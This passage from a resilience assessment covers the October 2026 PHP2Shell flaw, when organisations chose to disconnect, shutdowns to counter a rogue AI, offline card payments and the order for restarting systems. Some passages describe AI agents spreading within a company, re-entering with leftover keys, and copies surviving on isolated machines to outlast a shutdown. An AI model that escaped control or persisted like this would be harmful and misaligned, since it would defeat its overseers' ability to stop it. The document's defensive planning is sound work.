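3. Cash, paper, radio and hand-operated machinery cannot meet people's minimum needs.
4. Engineers cannot restore systems faster than they fail.
5. Shortages kill a large share of the population and break up the organizations that would lead a recovery.
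6. No surviving region keeps or rebuilds what it needs for a lasting society.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link in such a chain needs its own evidence, and that widespread infrastructure failure does not by itself show that a catastrophe would be permanent. They define irreversible collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity for a viable civilization. Recovery need not restore today's technology, and failing to recover within a fixed period does not prove that recovery is impossible. They also point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why none of them could adapt.

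The distinction is correct, and it shows how little evidence exists for the last two steps. But few disasters could meet its standard for irreversible collapse. A famine that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a century. Planners should care about the first four steps even if they think the sixth is almost impossible.

Estimates of the whole chain's probability tell us little because nobody has measured how likely each failure is to cause the next. Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly offer no number. If each of the six steps had a 50% chance after the one before it, the whole chain would have a 1.6% chance. If the first step had a 50% chance and each later step had a 90% chance after the one before it, the whole chain would have about a 30% chance.

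The strongest reply to the sceptics concerns the fourth step. After most outages, engineers fix a system once and it stays fixed. If software attacked many systems simultaneously and kept coming back, it could outlast repair. Suppose 100,000 essential systems are down and engineers restore 2,000 a day. They finish in 50 days if nothing fails again. If the software disables 5% of the working systems each day, the number working never rises above

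2,000 ÷ 0.05 = 40,000

At that point engineers restore 2,000 systems a day and lose 2,000 a day. If they run short of food or fuel and restore only 1,000 a day, the limit drops to 20,000. If they instead block enough of the software's routes to cut daily losses to 1%, the limit rises above 100,000 and they can restore every system.

The reply therefore depends on whether software could keep finding new routes faster than defenders close them, as the persistent botnet in Amodei's warning would have to. OpenAI's agents did this for a few weeks inside one company, but a single effective block was enough to stop older worms. The software would also need electricity and working computers, which would become scarcer as its attack succeeded.

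Physical damage would slow repair even if the software that caused it did not persist. Large power transformers currently take 12–24 months to make, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, so an attack that destroyed hundreds of them could leave areas without power long after engineers had removed the software. Cyberattacks on power grids have so far been much more limited.

Past outages cannot settle the argument, because most ended within days and the rest of the world kept working. They don't show how long a country could run on cash and paper, whether staff would keep coming to work without wages, or how quickly engineers could repair networks with no working network to use. They also don't prove that society would cope, since people recovering from them could usually phone a supplier or bring in food from somewhere else. Even Puerto Rico, whose blackout lasted long enough to test many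 buffers, received ships and repair crews from the US mainland, which still had power.

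## Deciding whether to disconnect systems to stop a disruption

When software disables systems as fast as engineers restore them, repairs won't last until the engineers cut off the software's access. Disconnecting systems can do this within minutes, but it also stops services that were still working. The aim is to disconnect as little as possible while still stopping the software.

### From one program to the whole internet

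The speeds below are planning estimates.

| What to cut | Who can order it | How fast it works | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process (a running program) | Whoever runs the computer | Seconds | The job the program was doing |
| Its passwords and keys | The account's owner or the login provider | Minutes, though open sessions may last for hours | Every other program that uses the same key |
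| One machine | IT or security staff | Minutes | Services that run only there |
| One organization | Usually senior managers | Minutes at a central gateway; hours by hand | Customers' access, remote work and updates |
| Traffic in one country | The government, through internet providers | Minutes to hours after the order | Most online services, and private links that use the same wires |
| The whole internet | Nobody | Unknown | Services worldwide, and the repair work itself |

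Stopping the program or withdrawing its password disrupts the least but is easy to get wrong. Staff may stop the wrong program, as Knight Capital's did, or stop the right one only for another program to restart it. Withdrawing one password does little if the software has collected others. Isolating a machine works even if nobody knows which program on it is at fault. Unplugging the network cable is usually better than cutting the power, because switching the machine off erases its working memory, which may hold evidence.

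An organization can also block traffic in only one direction. Blocking incoming connections keeps outsiders away from a vulnerable server. If a rogue agent is already inside, staff need to block outgoing connections too, because the agent could use them to send out data or reach the AI model that directs it.

A fast way to disconnect systems helps only if someone has the authority to use it. In lasi.lv's *"Cert.lv": PHP ievainojamības izgaismoja iestāžu kiberdrošības aklos punktus*, Dana Ludviga of Latvia's cyber incident agency says that the rules of many public bodies did not let IT managers take systems offline themselves, so they had to wait for senior managers to reply. A program that doubles its copies every hour would have 64 times as many after a six-hour wait. In October 2026, an emergency made organizations in many countries choose between disconnecting and staying exposed, and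 more Latvian institutions have since given their IT managers the authority to disconnect systems.

### Two flaws in PHP

PHP is a free programming language that runs on web servers. Roughly 70% of websites whose server language is identifiable use it, according to The Indian Express (2026). On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws that researchers had named PHP2Shell.

Both mistakes involve how PHP handles a visitor's request that fails. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. After certain fatal errors, PHP could also keep pointing to memory that belonged to the previous request. Either mistake could let an attacker run code on the server without a password.

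The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of a memory problem in PHP in 2024. The security team could not agree on a fix, because each proposal had drawbacks and nobody knew of a practical attack. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which had used an OpenAI model in its research, reported a practical attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The security company Wiz, which also used AI tools, reported more ways to attack on 24 August.

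The developers planned to keep the flaws secret until they published the fix on 22 October. The table shows how that plan failed. Most of the times in it come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which summarizes the foundation's account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to use the flaws against a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online |
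| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce the fix and bring it forward by a day |
| 20 October, 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard releases files containing the fix |
| 21 October, 09:45 | Finland starts blocking public traffic to government services |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the fix to everyone |

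One of the people who posted the reference numbers, a self-employed consultant, wanted to warn others. He apologized and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended his company's early release, saying he had consulted several researchers first. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix for more than six hours while most users were still waiting for it.

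### Patch or go offline

The American and British cybersecurity authorities advised organizations to disconnect services they could not patch, according to Helsinki Times' *AI-discovered security flaws trigger website shutdowns worldwide*. Most organizations had no patch to install before 14:00. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) says the advance notice gave a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 but did not describe the flaws or list the affected versions, so administrators had to assume every installation was vulnerable.

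Finland's government IT provider, Valtori, cut off incoming public traffic more than four hours before the fix for critical security flaws arrived. Helsinki Times' *Government websites shut down in Finland over critical security flaws* reports that traffic inside the government kept running, so Valtori did not disconnect everything it could have.

Many others disconnected services that day. The Netherlands took government portals offline, and some Port of Rotterdam services went down. Denmark suspended a platform that schools use to communicate. In Japan, Mizuho's banking and securities arms halted services, and Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some of its own. More than 30 British government services were still offline the next day, according to Business Standard's *Governments, firms rush to patch PHP flaws as cyberattacks surge globally* (2026).

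Valtori warned that full restoration could take days or even weeks. By Friday afternoon it had repaired the systems most important to citizens, including the national login service, the population register and the police's online services, as Lapin Kansa's *Valtori* (2026) reports. Valtori's director general, Hannu Naumanen, still expected updating everything to take more than a week.

Latvia had similar results. Within two days, organizations had updated 95% of the important state and infrastructure systems that needed the fix and reopened them to Latvian internet addresses. Most became available from abroad the following week. Reopening to domestic addresses first restores service to most citizens and blocks much of the automated scanning from abroad, but a determined intruder could get around the restriction by renting or hijacking a computer in Latvia.

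Disconnecting a system can also remove a defence. On 20 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, disconnected a cloud service that hosts volunteers' programs, including ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism from Wikipedia. Volunteers maintain these programs themselves, so the foundation could not be sure that everyone had installed the fix for vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP. The service was still off six days later, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Hur sårbarheterna i PHP påverkar Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026).

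### Whether any attack succeeded

Free Press Journal reports that in the first days, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none of the attempts they had seen had worked, while the security firm watchTowr said it had observed exploitation. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the fix and millions soon afterwards. But a count of attempts doesn't show whether any succeeded, and early reports of intrusions were unreliable. Palo Alto Networks linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency on 23 October and withdrew the claim two days later, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

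Stronger evidence began to appear on 24 October, when attackers took control of a decoy server that a researcher had made easy to attack. The security firm Dream then reported that an intruder had compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) adds that two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks, which made the firewalls, says it independently verified the attacker's tools and results, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

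The officials and the security firms could both have been right, because the officials described what they had seen in the first days and the attacks Dream reported came slightly later. The attacks it reported included some on firewalls in Japan, so if the firm is right, the Japanese statement was soon out of date.

The firewalls were vulnerable because the web page for changing their settings runs on PHP, and the owners had left it open to the internet. An organization that took its website offline but left such a page open lost the use of its website and was still at serious risk. Blocking outside access to the settings page would have caused much less disruption, because only a few administrators need it.

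Two weeks after the fix, the security company Kaspersky had found no confirmed large-scale compromise. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports Kaspersky's explanation that attackers have to adapt each attack to the server's PHP version, memory settings and applications.

A later assessment, from 19 November, is more worrying. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) says Check Point, another security company, found attacks on its own security gateways dating back to 30 October. Some of the attacks used destructive tools against the software that lets one physical computer run many virtual ones. On the same day, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of about 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched. Some victims may not know that an intruder got in, but if attackers could take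 over any unpatched server at will, many more owners would probably have noticed by then.

### A break-even calculation

Disconnection is worth its cost when

p > C ÷ L

Here p is the chance of a successful attack if the system stays connected, C is the cost of disconnecting it, and L is the loss that disconnection would avoid. Suppose an organization loses €1 million a day while offline, needs two days to patch, and would lose €100 million in an attack. Then C is €2 million and L is €100 million, so disconnecting is worthwhile if p is above 2 ÷ 100 = 2%.

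Dream's figures show how much p can differ between owners. The attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls on the open internet, cut it to a shortlist of 240 in selected countries with suitable versions, and compromised 24. That is 0.13% of the full list but 10% of the shortlist. With a threshold of 2%, disconnecting would have been a mistake for the average owner on the full list but sensible for those on the shortlist. Nobody had these figures on 21 October, so an organization that disconnected then and was not attacked later did not necessarily make a mistake.

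L should include only the losses that disconnection can prevent. Amazon advised organizations to search their records from 17 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026), and an intruder who entered that day would already have been inside. If disconnection would therefore prevent only half of the €100 million loss, the threshold doubles to 4%.

Partial protection lowers p, the chance of a successful attack. If a filter that blocks suspicious requests cuts p from 3% to 1%, for example, staying online behind the filter becomes the better choice. Wolf Richter, who runs a financial news site, relied on filters and stayed online until his hosting company installed the patch that afternoon, though he admitted that he was also "hoping for the best". His site was apparently unharmed, but one site's luck is weak evidence about the odds, and Cloudflare warned that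 its filters were no substitute for patching.

Managers should repeat the calculation each day without counting money they have already lost. If one more day offline costs €1 million and the possible loss is still €100 million, they should stay offline only if the chance of an attack that day is above 1%.

### When thousands decide at once

The formula leaves out dependencies between organizations. Suppose a tax office's customers sign in through a national login service, and that service disconnects. The tax office loses its online customers whether or not it stays connected, so disconnecting adds almost nothing to its losses, and its threshold for doing so falls close to zero. Disconnections can therefore spread along the same dependencies as failures, and reach services that would otherwise have stayed online.

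The login service also has to consider other people's losses. Suppose each day offline would cost it €1 million and cost each of the 40 services that depend on it €0.5 million. Two days offline would then cost €42 million in total. If an attack would cost the login service €100 million and the other services nothing, the threshold rises from 2% to 42%. But an intruder in the login service might also reach the other 40, and if each of them would lose €100 million as well, the avoidable loss is €4.1 billion and the threshold is about 1%. A login service that counts only its own losses could therefore be too quick or too slow to disconnect.

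When many organisations disconnect at once, the effects of each day offline also change. A customer whose bank has shut its app can normally pay with another bank's card, but not if all the banks disconnect together. Patching takes longer when everyone calls the same hosting companies and technicians. However, taking a vulnerable server offline stops attackers from hijacking it to attack other systems, a benefit its owner has little reason to consider.

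A national agency can see more of these effects than any single organization. It could ask the owners of shared login and payment services to stay online behind strict filters and patch first, while less urgent sites go offline until their turn to patch. But filtering would be the wrong choice for a login service if an attack is already succeeding and the filter cannot stop it.

### Shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI

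In October, administrators knew which program was vulnerable, even if some had trouble finding every copy of it. A rogue AI that had copied itself to unknown machines in many countries would leave them without a list of what to isolate. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the American research institute RAND examined what governments could try then:

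- detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids
- shut down the internet worldwide
- release software to fight the AI, either simple self-copying programs that compete with it for computers or another AI that hunts it

Vermeer found serious problems with all of these options. The electromagnetic pulse could cause the kind of worldwide grid failure that Moersdorf and colleagues modelled. Self-copying software would be a second worm, and its makers might lose control of it, as Robert Morris did with his.

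Shutting down the internet would destroy less than the other options, but it would be hard to complete. Engineers could withdraw the routes that networks announce to each other, disable the domain name system or disconnect cables. But no organization has the authority to close all of the internet's networks. If each of 190 governments independently had a 99% chance of joining in, the chance of all of them joining would be about 15%. A shutdown in most countries might still slow the AI, but the AI could keep running in the others.

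Some governments can order a national internet shutdown. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming war or a threat of war. Congress wrote it long before the internet existed, and no president has used it to shut the internet down, so it is unclear whether the law would apply to an AI that no country controls.

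India's rules, issued in 2024, are more specific. The top home affairs official in the national government or a state government can suspend telecoms services in a public emergency or for public safety. An order can last up to 15 days, and a committee must review it within five days. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government must publish such orders and cannot suspend the internet indefinitely.

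The technical work of disconnecting a country from the internet can be quick. In January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect during mass protests, and most of the country's internet routes disappeared in less than an hour. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, put the direct cost of the five-day shutdown at about $90 million, mainly in lost telecoms revenue. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated in 2016 that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over one year had cost at least $2.4 billion. Both figures are estimates because nobody can observe the business that would have taken place.

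Deloitte estimated in the same year that a shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. A country of 60 million would lose about $142 million a day, or $2 billion over two weeks. If the shutdown prevented $50 billion of damage, the threshold would be 4%. If a complete shutdown cost ten times as much, because it also stopped card payments and food orders, the threshold would be 40%. Deloitte's figure predates much of today's reliance on cloud services, so the true cost is probably well above $2 billion.

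### Whether to prepare such a power

The main argument for preparing a shutdown is that an improvised one would be slower and do more harm. Officials can decide in advance who may give the order, which links hospitals and power companies keep, and when the order expires. They can rehearse the shutdown in one region at night. Planning and rehearsal cost little compared with even one day's shutdown. But being able to disconnect systems quickly helps less if nobody notices the danger. OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face for days before an alert led the company to shut them down.

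Defenders also need the network to get fixes, as administrators did on 21 October when they downloaded the PHP fix over the internet. If governments had shut the internet down an hour before the fix was released, servers would have been safe from outside attack during the shutdown but still vulnerable when it ended. A shutdown plan therefore needs a separate channel for delivering fixes and letting engineers talk to each other, and it must have few enough users for staff to watch it closely.

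Copies of the AI could also survive on isolated machines. A server with electricity and the model's files can run the model without a connection, and a copy could stay inactive until the network returns. Shutting down the network would stop copies from coordinating or taking over more machines, but someone would still have to find them. If a country had to check a million servers and 10,000 inspectors each checked ten a day, it would take ten days. If 5,000 of the servers held copies and the inspectors missed 1% of those, copies would remain on 50 servers.

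Abuse is the best-documented danger. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, 84 of them in India. Governments ordered many of them during protests and conflicts, and some to stop cheating in school exams. A government that wanted to silence its opponents could claim that a rogue AI was loose, and people without a connection would struggle to check. Expiry dates and independent review would help, but India's example shows that a government may still order shutdowns often despite legal limits.

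A government could avoid some of these problems by preparing to disconnect individual data centres while leaving homes, shops and news websites online. Large AI models need specialized computers, many of which sit in a limited number of data centres. Disconnecting these centres would cost less than a national shutdown and be less useful for silencing protesters, but it would still interrupt the hospitals and banks that rent computers in the same buildings. It would also miss copies of the AI running on stolen machines elsewhere, so it would work best early, before the AI had spread.

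## Running essential services offline and restoring them

People still need food, medicine and a way to pay until engineers restore the network, whether it was cut by a fault, an intruder or a deliberate disconnection. A fallback will help them only if it works without the failed components, staff have practised using it, and it can handle enough demand.

Customers in Norway can withdraw cash at the tills of about 1,450 grocery shops, and these withdrawals make up a large part of the cash services banks offer. But according to *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026), a report from the country's central bank, Norges Bank, the service stops when card terminals switch to their own offline mode. Shops therefore can't provide these withdrawals while they are taking card payments offline.

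Practice matters because shop staff may have nobody to ask for help. Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, warns in *Payment recommendations for merchants in physical commerce* (2025) that a shop may be unable to reach its head office or payment company, so staff need to know how to switch on offline card payments themselves.

The hardest part of falling back on cash is handling the volume of payments. Cash makes up only about 3% of payments in Norwegian shops. If it had to replace all other payment methods, shops would take cash about 33 times as often, and few keep enough change for that.

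### When paper carries 30% of the work

Suppose a pharmacy normally fills 200 prescriptions a day but can fill only 60 on paper. Each day, 40 patients urgently need medicine such as insulin or a newly prescribed antibiotic. The other 160 are collecting regular tablets and still have enough for seven days, including the day they come in.

If staff serve people in order of arrival, about 28 of the 40 urgent patients go without on the first day. If they serve whoever will run out soonest, nobody goes without for the first eight days.

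| Day | Patients who cannot wait | Prescriptions filled | Queue at closing time | Patients without medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| 7 | 40 | 60 | 980 | 0 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 | 1,120 | 0 |
| 9 | 200 | 60 | 1,260 | 140 |

The queue grows by 140 prescriptions a day from the start, but the harm begins on day 9, when all the regular patients who came on day 2 run out of medicine together. If the software returns after day 8 and the pharmacy can fill 250 prescriptions a day, clearing the queue takes 1,120 ÷ 50 ≈ 22 days. The pharmacy could use extra staff to fill more prescriptions on paper, as the care homes that lost MediMap did.

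### Food, medicines and transport

A food depot can move more goods by hand if it offers less choice. Staff can load identical pallets of perhaps 50 staple products instead of picking each shop's order from thousands, and base the number of pallets each shop gets on its usual sales. Some shops will get too much rice, but none has to place an order. Shops can sell the goods for cash from a printed price list, with a limit per customer on items such as infant formula.

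Public reserves help with longer disruptions. Switzerland requires companies to hold roughly three to four months' consumption of staples such as wheat, rice, sugar and cooking oil. But turning wheat into bread requires a mill and a bakery, and both need electricity. For the first few days, food already in shops and homes is more useful.

British law lets a pharmacist supply most prescription drugs in an emergency without a new prescription. The pharmacist has to speak to the patient, confirm that a prescriber has ordered the drug before, and judge that the need is immediate. The limit is generally 30 days' treatment, or five days for some controlled drugs, and the rule does not cover strong opioids such as morphine. Many American states have similar rules, often with a 72-hour limit on the supply. A printed list of medicines, doses and allergies makes an emergency supply safer.

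French manufacturers generally have to hold at least two months' stock of medicines that patients cannot safely go without. This stock protects patients if a factory stops, but not if a wholesaler's software fails and nobody can deliver it.

A railway can run a reduced timetable without its usual signalling computers if staff confirm by phone that each section of track is clear. If the longest section takes 15 minutes to clear, a line that normally carries 12 trains an hour can carry only four. If drivers go out and back on the same line, crews and trains finish where they started, so the railway doesn't need software to find them the next morning. Planners can time the four trains to suit hospital shifts and food depots.

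### How a card works offline

According to *Offline payments*, a guide from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, a customer paying by card offline inserts the card into the terminal and enters the PIN. The card's own chip then approves the amount, the terminal saves the payment, and the shop sends it on when the connection returns.

The bank cannot check the customer's balance at that moment, or whether someone has reported the card stolen. Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) describes four ways the Swedish scheme limits the risk:

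- The customer needs the physical card and its PIN, so a stolen card is not enough.
- Each purchase has a ceiling of at least 2,000 kronor, roughly €200, up to which the bank that issued the card bears the loss.
- The chip also limits total offline spending, and the allowance resets only when the card makes an online payment.
- Terminals try to connect first, so that a thief cannot simply choose to pay offline.

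A thief with the PIN could still spend the full allowance, but only once. In Latvia the limit is €200 a card, according to Press.lv's *Будут ли работать офлайн-платежи в кризисной ситуации* (2026). A very low limit would reduce losses from theft but leave customers unable to buy food. The Riksbank wants the total to cover a household's food, medicine and fuel for a week.

### Were the Nordic plans met?

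Reuters' *Exclusive-Nordics and Estonia plan offline card payment back-up if internet cut* (2025) reported in May 2025 that Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia were planning offline card systems in case of sabotage or other internet failures. By late 2026, they had made uneven progress.

Sweden launched offline card payments on its target date, 1 July 2026. Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) lists seven card issuers that have joined. Some older cards may have lower limits until the banks update or replace them. Customers cannot yet make offline payments with Swish, the country's popular phone payment service.

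In Denmark, most national supermarket chains were ready for the card payment contingency measure by the spring. In *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*, the Danish Payments Council expected 40% of pharmacies to join in June and the rest by the end of September. O'Dwyer, in *Denmark readies emergency reserve bank*, gives the end of the year as the completion date for the whole system. The system also accepts cards stored on phones, which account for one in three payments in shops.

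Norway already had a backup for its domestic cards. According to BankAxept's *Backup solution*, customers confirm payments with a PIN, or with a signature and identification, and purchases above 2,500 kroner need the bank's approval. Estonia's system works in a limited number of shops. Finland appears to be furthest behind. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Suomeen työstetään järjestelmää, joka mahdollistaisi maksamisen verkkokatkosten aikana* reported that Finnish officials were still working out the design and had no firm timetable.

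Iceland followed with offline payments from July, limited to 50,000 krónur per card, and Swiss banks and shops aim for a broad launch by the end of 2027, according to PCtipp's *Offline-Kartenzahlungen im Detailhandel bis Ende 2027*.

The most useful evidence that such cards work comes from a real failure at Nets, a payment company, in May 2026. Ulrik Nødgaard, the governor of Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, said in its *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) that many grocery customers did not notice the failure. The bank helped create the system and gave no count of successful payments, but serious problems at supermarket tills would have been hard to hide.

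### What can still stop a payment

Offline card payments need a terminal with power, so they solve only part of the problem in a blackout. Customers also have to prepare. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026) explains that older cards need one purchase with a PIN to activate offline payment, and that customers can't look up a forgotten PIN in a banking app when the internet is down.

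Sweden has also required grocery shops and pharmacies to accept cash since July 2026, according to mobiFlip's *Schweden vollzieht die Bargeld-Wende*, which cites the 2021 attack on Coop as one reason. That attack stopped the tills themselves, so a duty to accept cash would not have kept the shops open unless they had another way to record sales. Norges Bank more usefully recommends a separate backup cash register that also accepts cash.

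Customers also need a way to get cash. Latvia requires certain cash machines to be available for at least 14 hours a day, with a reliable connection and power supply, according to Latvijas Banka's *Access to critical financial services*. Households can reduce the queues at those machines by keeping cash at home. Denmark suggests about 250 kroner a person, Sweden 1,000 kronor an adult, and Estonia enough for a week's emergency spending. Danmarks Nationalbank also advises having two cards from different networks, which helps if only one network fails.

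### Systems that need each other to start

Services can use paper and cash for a while during repairs, but the repairs can stall when two broken systems each need the other to start. A power station, for example, needs electricity for its pumps and controls before it can generate any.

After a complete blackout, grid operators use "black start" plants, often hydroelectric ones that can start from batteries or a small diesel generator. These send larger plants the power they need to start. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand equal, then join neighbouring areas once their generators are running in step. Operators have to keep some generating capacity spare, because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start at once.

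During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, Spain could draw power from France and Morocco within about half an hour. Portugal's only land neighbour is Spain, so it relied on its own two black start plants. According to ENTSO-E, both failed to start at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26 Spanish time, almost four and five hours after the collapse.

Facebook had a similar problem on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command to measure the capacity of the network connecting the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them instead, and a bug in the program meant to block such commands let it through. Facebook's DNS servers were designed to withdraw their BGP routes when they could not reach a data centre, to avoid sending users to a broken site. All the servers therefore withdrew their routes at once, and nobody could look up Facebook's addresses.

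Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours. Engineers could not connect remotely to undo the change that caused the outage, and many of their internal tools relied on the DNS that had failed. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. After repairing the network, engineers brought services back gradually, because a sudden rise of tens of megawatts in power use could have damaged electrical equipment.

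### Finding the loops and choosing an order

An organization can find such loops beforehand by listing what each system needs in order to start, which differs from what it needs to keep running. For example, a server may run for months without the login service but require a login after it restarts. The company below is hypothetical.

| System | What must be working before it starts |
|---|---|
| Internal network | Electricity |
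| Server platform | Network, login |
| DNS | Network, server platform |
| Login | DNS, server platform |
| Backup store | Login |
| Ordering program | Login, server platform, backup store |

To find circular dependencies that would block a restart, staff list what each system needs to start. They cross off each system whose needs are already met, and repeat until they can cross off no more. If any systems remain, staff pick one and trace its unmet needs from system to system until a name comes up twice, which identifies the loop. For example, if the network needs only electricity and electricity is available, staff can cross off the network. They can't cross off the server platform or the login service, because each needs the other to start.

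An emergency account on the server platform that works without the login service lets staff start the platform while that service is still down. They can keep the account's password on paper in a safe. They then restore the network, server platform, DNS, login service, backup store and ordering program, in that order.

If several systems are ready for repair but engineers can work on only one at a time, they can divide the harm each failure causes per hour by the hours its repair will take, and start with the highest result. Suppose a broken till system prevents 400 purchases an hour and takes two hours to repair, while a broken website prevents 600 and takes six hours. The results are 200 and 100, so engineers should repair the tills first. That order loses 400 × 2 + 600 × 8 = 5,600 purchases, while repairing the website first loses 600 × 6 + 400 × 8 = 6,800. The method assumes that the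 harm per hour stays constant, so engineers should recalculate when a buffer is about to run out.

### Clean copies and returning intruders

Backups help only if at least one predates the intrusion. If a company keeps nightly copies for 14 days and an intruder entered 20 days ago, every copy may contain the intruder's changes. Older copies are more likely to be clean, but restoring one means re-entering more data. The company should therefore also keep a few much older copies, including at least one that nobody can alter over the network, which Maersk lacked for its login records.

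Some organizations have no second copy of their data. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which officials had not backed up elsewhere because the storage system was so large.

A clean copy can also contain the weakness that let the intruder in, so engineers have to fix it before reconnecting. Even then, an AI agent might get back in by finding another weakness or, as OpenAI's agents did, by using leftover keys.

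To restore a system more safely, engineers install software from the original supplier, add data from a checked copy, and replace every password and key. They then run the system on an isolated network and watch for unexpected outgoing connections. This takes longer than installing updates, which itself took Finland's government a long time after the PHP warning.

Careful checks on each machine may still not be enough. If an organization restores 200 servers and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an undetected back door, the chance that at least one does is

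1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Cutting the chance of missing a back door to 0.1% per server lowers the chance of missing at least one to 18%. Engineers should therefore reconnect servers in small groups and restrict traffic between the groups, so that one missed back door doesn't give an intruder access to all of them.

### Exercises that switch something off

A tabletop exercise can show who has the authority to start a recovery plan, but checking that a backup generator works requires running it. Estonia's central bank held a live test on 10 June 2026, when it arranged to cut communications for an hour at six shops, one from each of the largest grocery chains. According to BB.LV's *Paying with cards without internet* (2026), only a few customers could not pay, mostly young people with a phone but no physical card.

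The result is encouraging because 83% of Estonian card payments are normally contactless, according to figures published that April by Eesti Pank, the central bank. Most people evidently had a card with them and could remember the PIN. But the test lasted an hour on a Wednesday morning, so it doesn't show whether offline payments would work on a busy evening or whether terminals can store a week of payments. In November, a Rimi supermarket in Riga ran a similar test that included self-service tills.

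Before its 2021 outage, Facebook regularly practised losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but it had never practised losing the network between all its data centres, which is what failed. The company still credited its drills with helping it return to normal safely. An organization can design a more useful exercise by switching off the shared component whose loss its assessment found would do the most damage, starting on a small scale.

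In 2024, the European Central Bank tested 109 banks with a scenario in which an attack had corrupted the databases of their main systems. The banks answered questions and supplied documents, and 28 also had to carry out a recovery test. The ECB found that banks generally had recovery plans but needed to improve them. The results for the other 81 are weaker evidence that they could recover, because a written plan can include systems that each need the other running before they can start, without anyone having noticed.

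Staff need to set targets before a test. The recovery-time target is the longest acceptable outage, and the recovery-point target is how much recent work, measured in time, the organization can accept losing. The pharmacy in the earlier example should aim to recover within eight days. If recovery takes ten days in a rehearsal, the pharmacy needs to either recover faster or increase its capacity to work on paper. From the end of 2026, Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a complete blackout, and all of it within five days.

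### What the EU requires of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Most have to test the systems behind their critical functions, including the switch to backup equipment, at least once a year. When they restore data on their own systems, they must use equipment separate from the system that failed. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, have two hours to recover their critical functions.

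Regulators also select important companies for a harder test at least every three years, in which specialists imitate a real attacker against live systems. Norway adopted DORA in July 2025 and has started with 15 to 20 of its largest financial companies. Norges Bank's lessons from such tests include these:

- Defences are strong where systems face the internet but sometimes weaker inside, which lets an intruder who gets in reach more systems.
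- Companies buy good detection software but do not always adjust it to their own networks, so it can miss warnings.
- Many use the same security firms, which might be unable to help all their customers at once.

Banks' recovery plans may all count on the same specialists. A bank cannot fix this by passing its own test, but regulators can find the overlap by comparing the plans. The tests also concentrate on intrusion, so a bank could detect the attackers quickly and still not know how long it would take to rebuild all its systems from nothing.

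### Duties outside banking

| | Operators of essential services | Their suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The NIS2 directive requires backups, recovery plans and a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. A second directive covers physical threats. | NIS2 covers cloud companies and data centres directly. DORA lets EU authorities inspect the technology companies most important to finance. |
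| UK | Rules from 2018 cover energy, transport, water and health. Since March 2025, banks have had to keep disruption to important services within limits they set themselves. | The government introduced a bill in November 2025 to cover data centres and companies that manage other organizations' IT. |
| US | Duties vary by sector. Grid operators must test their recovery plans, and banks must report serious incidents within 36 hours. | Mostly contracts, with some direct supervision of companies that serve banks. |

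A 2022 American law also requires operators in many sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once detailed rules from the cybersecurity agency CISA take effect.

Reporting rules help others prepare but don't keep a service running. Recovery rules do more to keep it running, but often leave gaps in areas this assessment identified as important. Britain's 2018 rules do not cover supermarkets, and no general American law requires a grocery chain to be able to sell food without its software. Estonia's payment rules are more specific. According to Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, payment companies must be ready to accept customers' payment instructions in at least one way besides the usual one.

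### Three days of supplies at home

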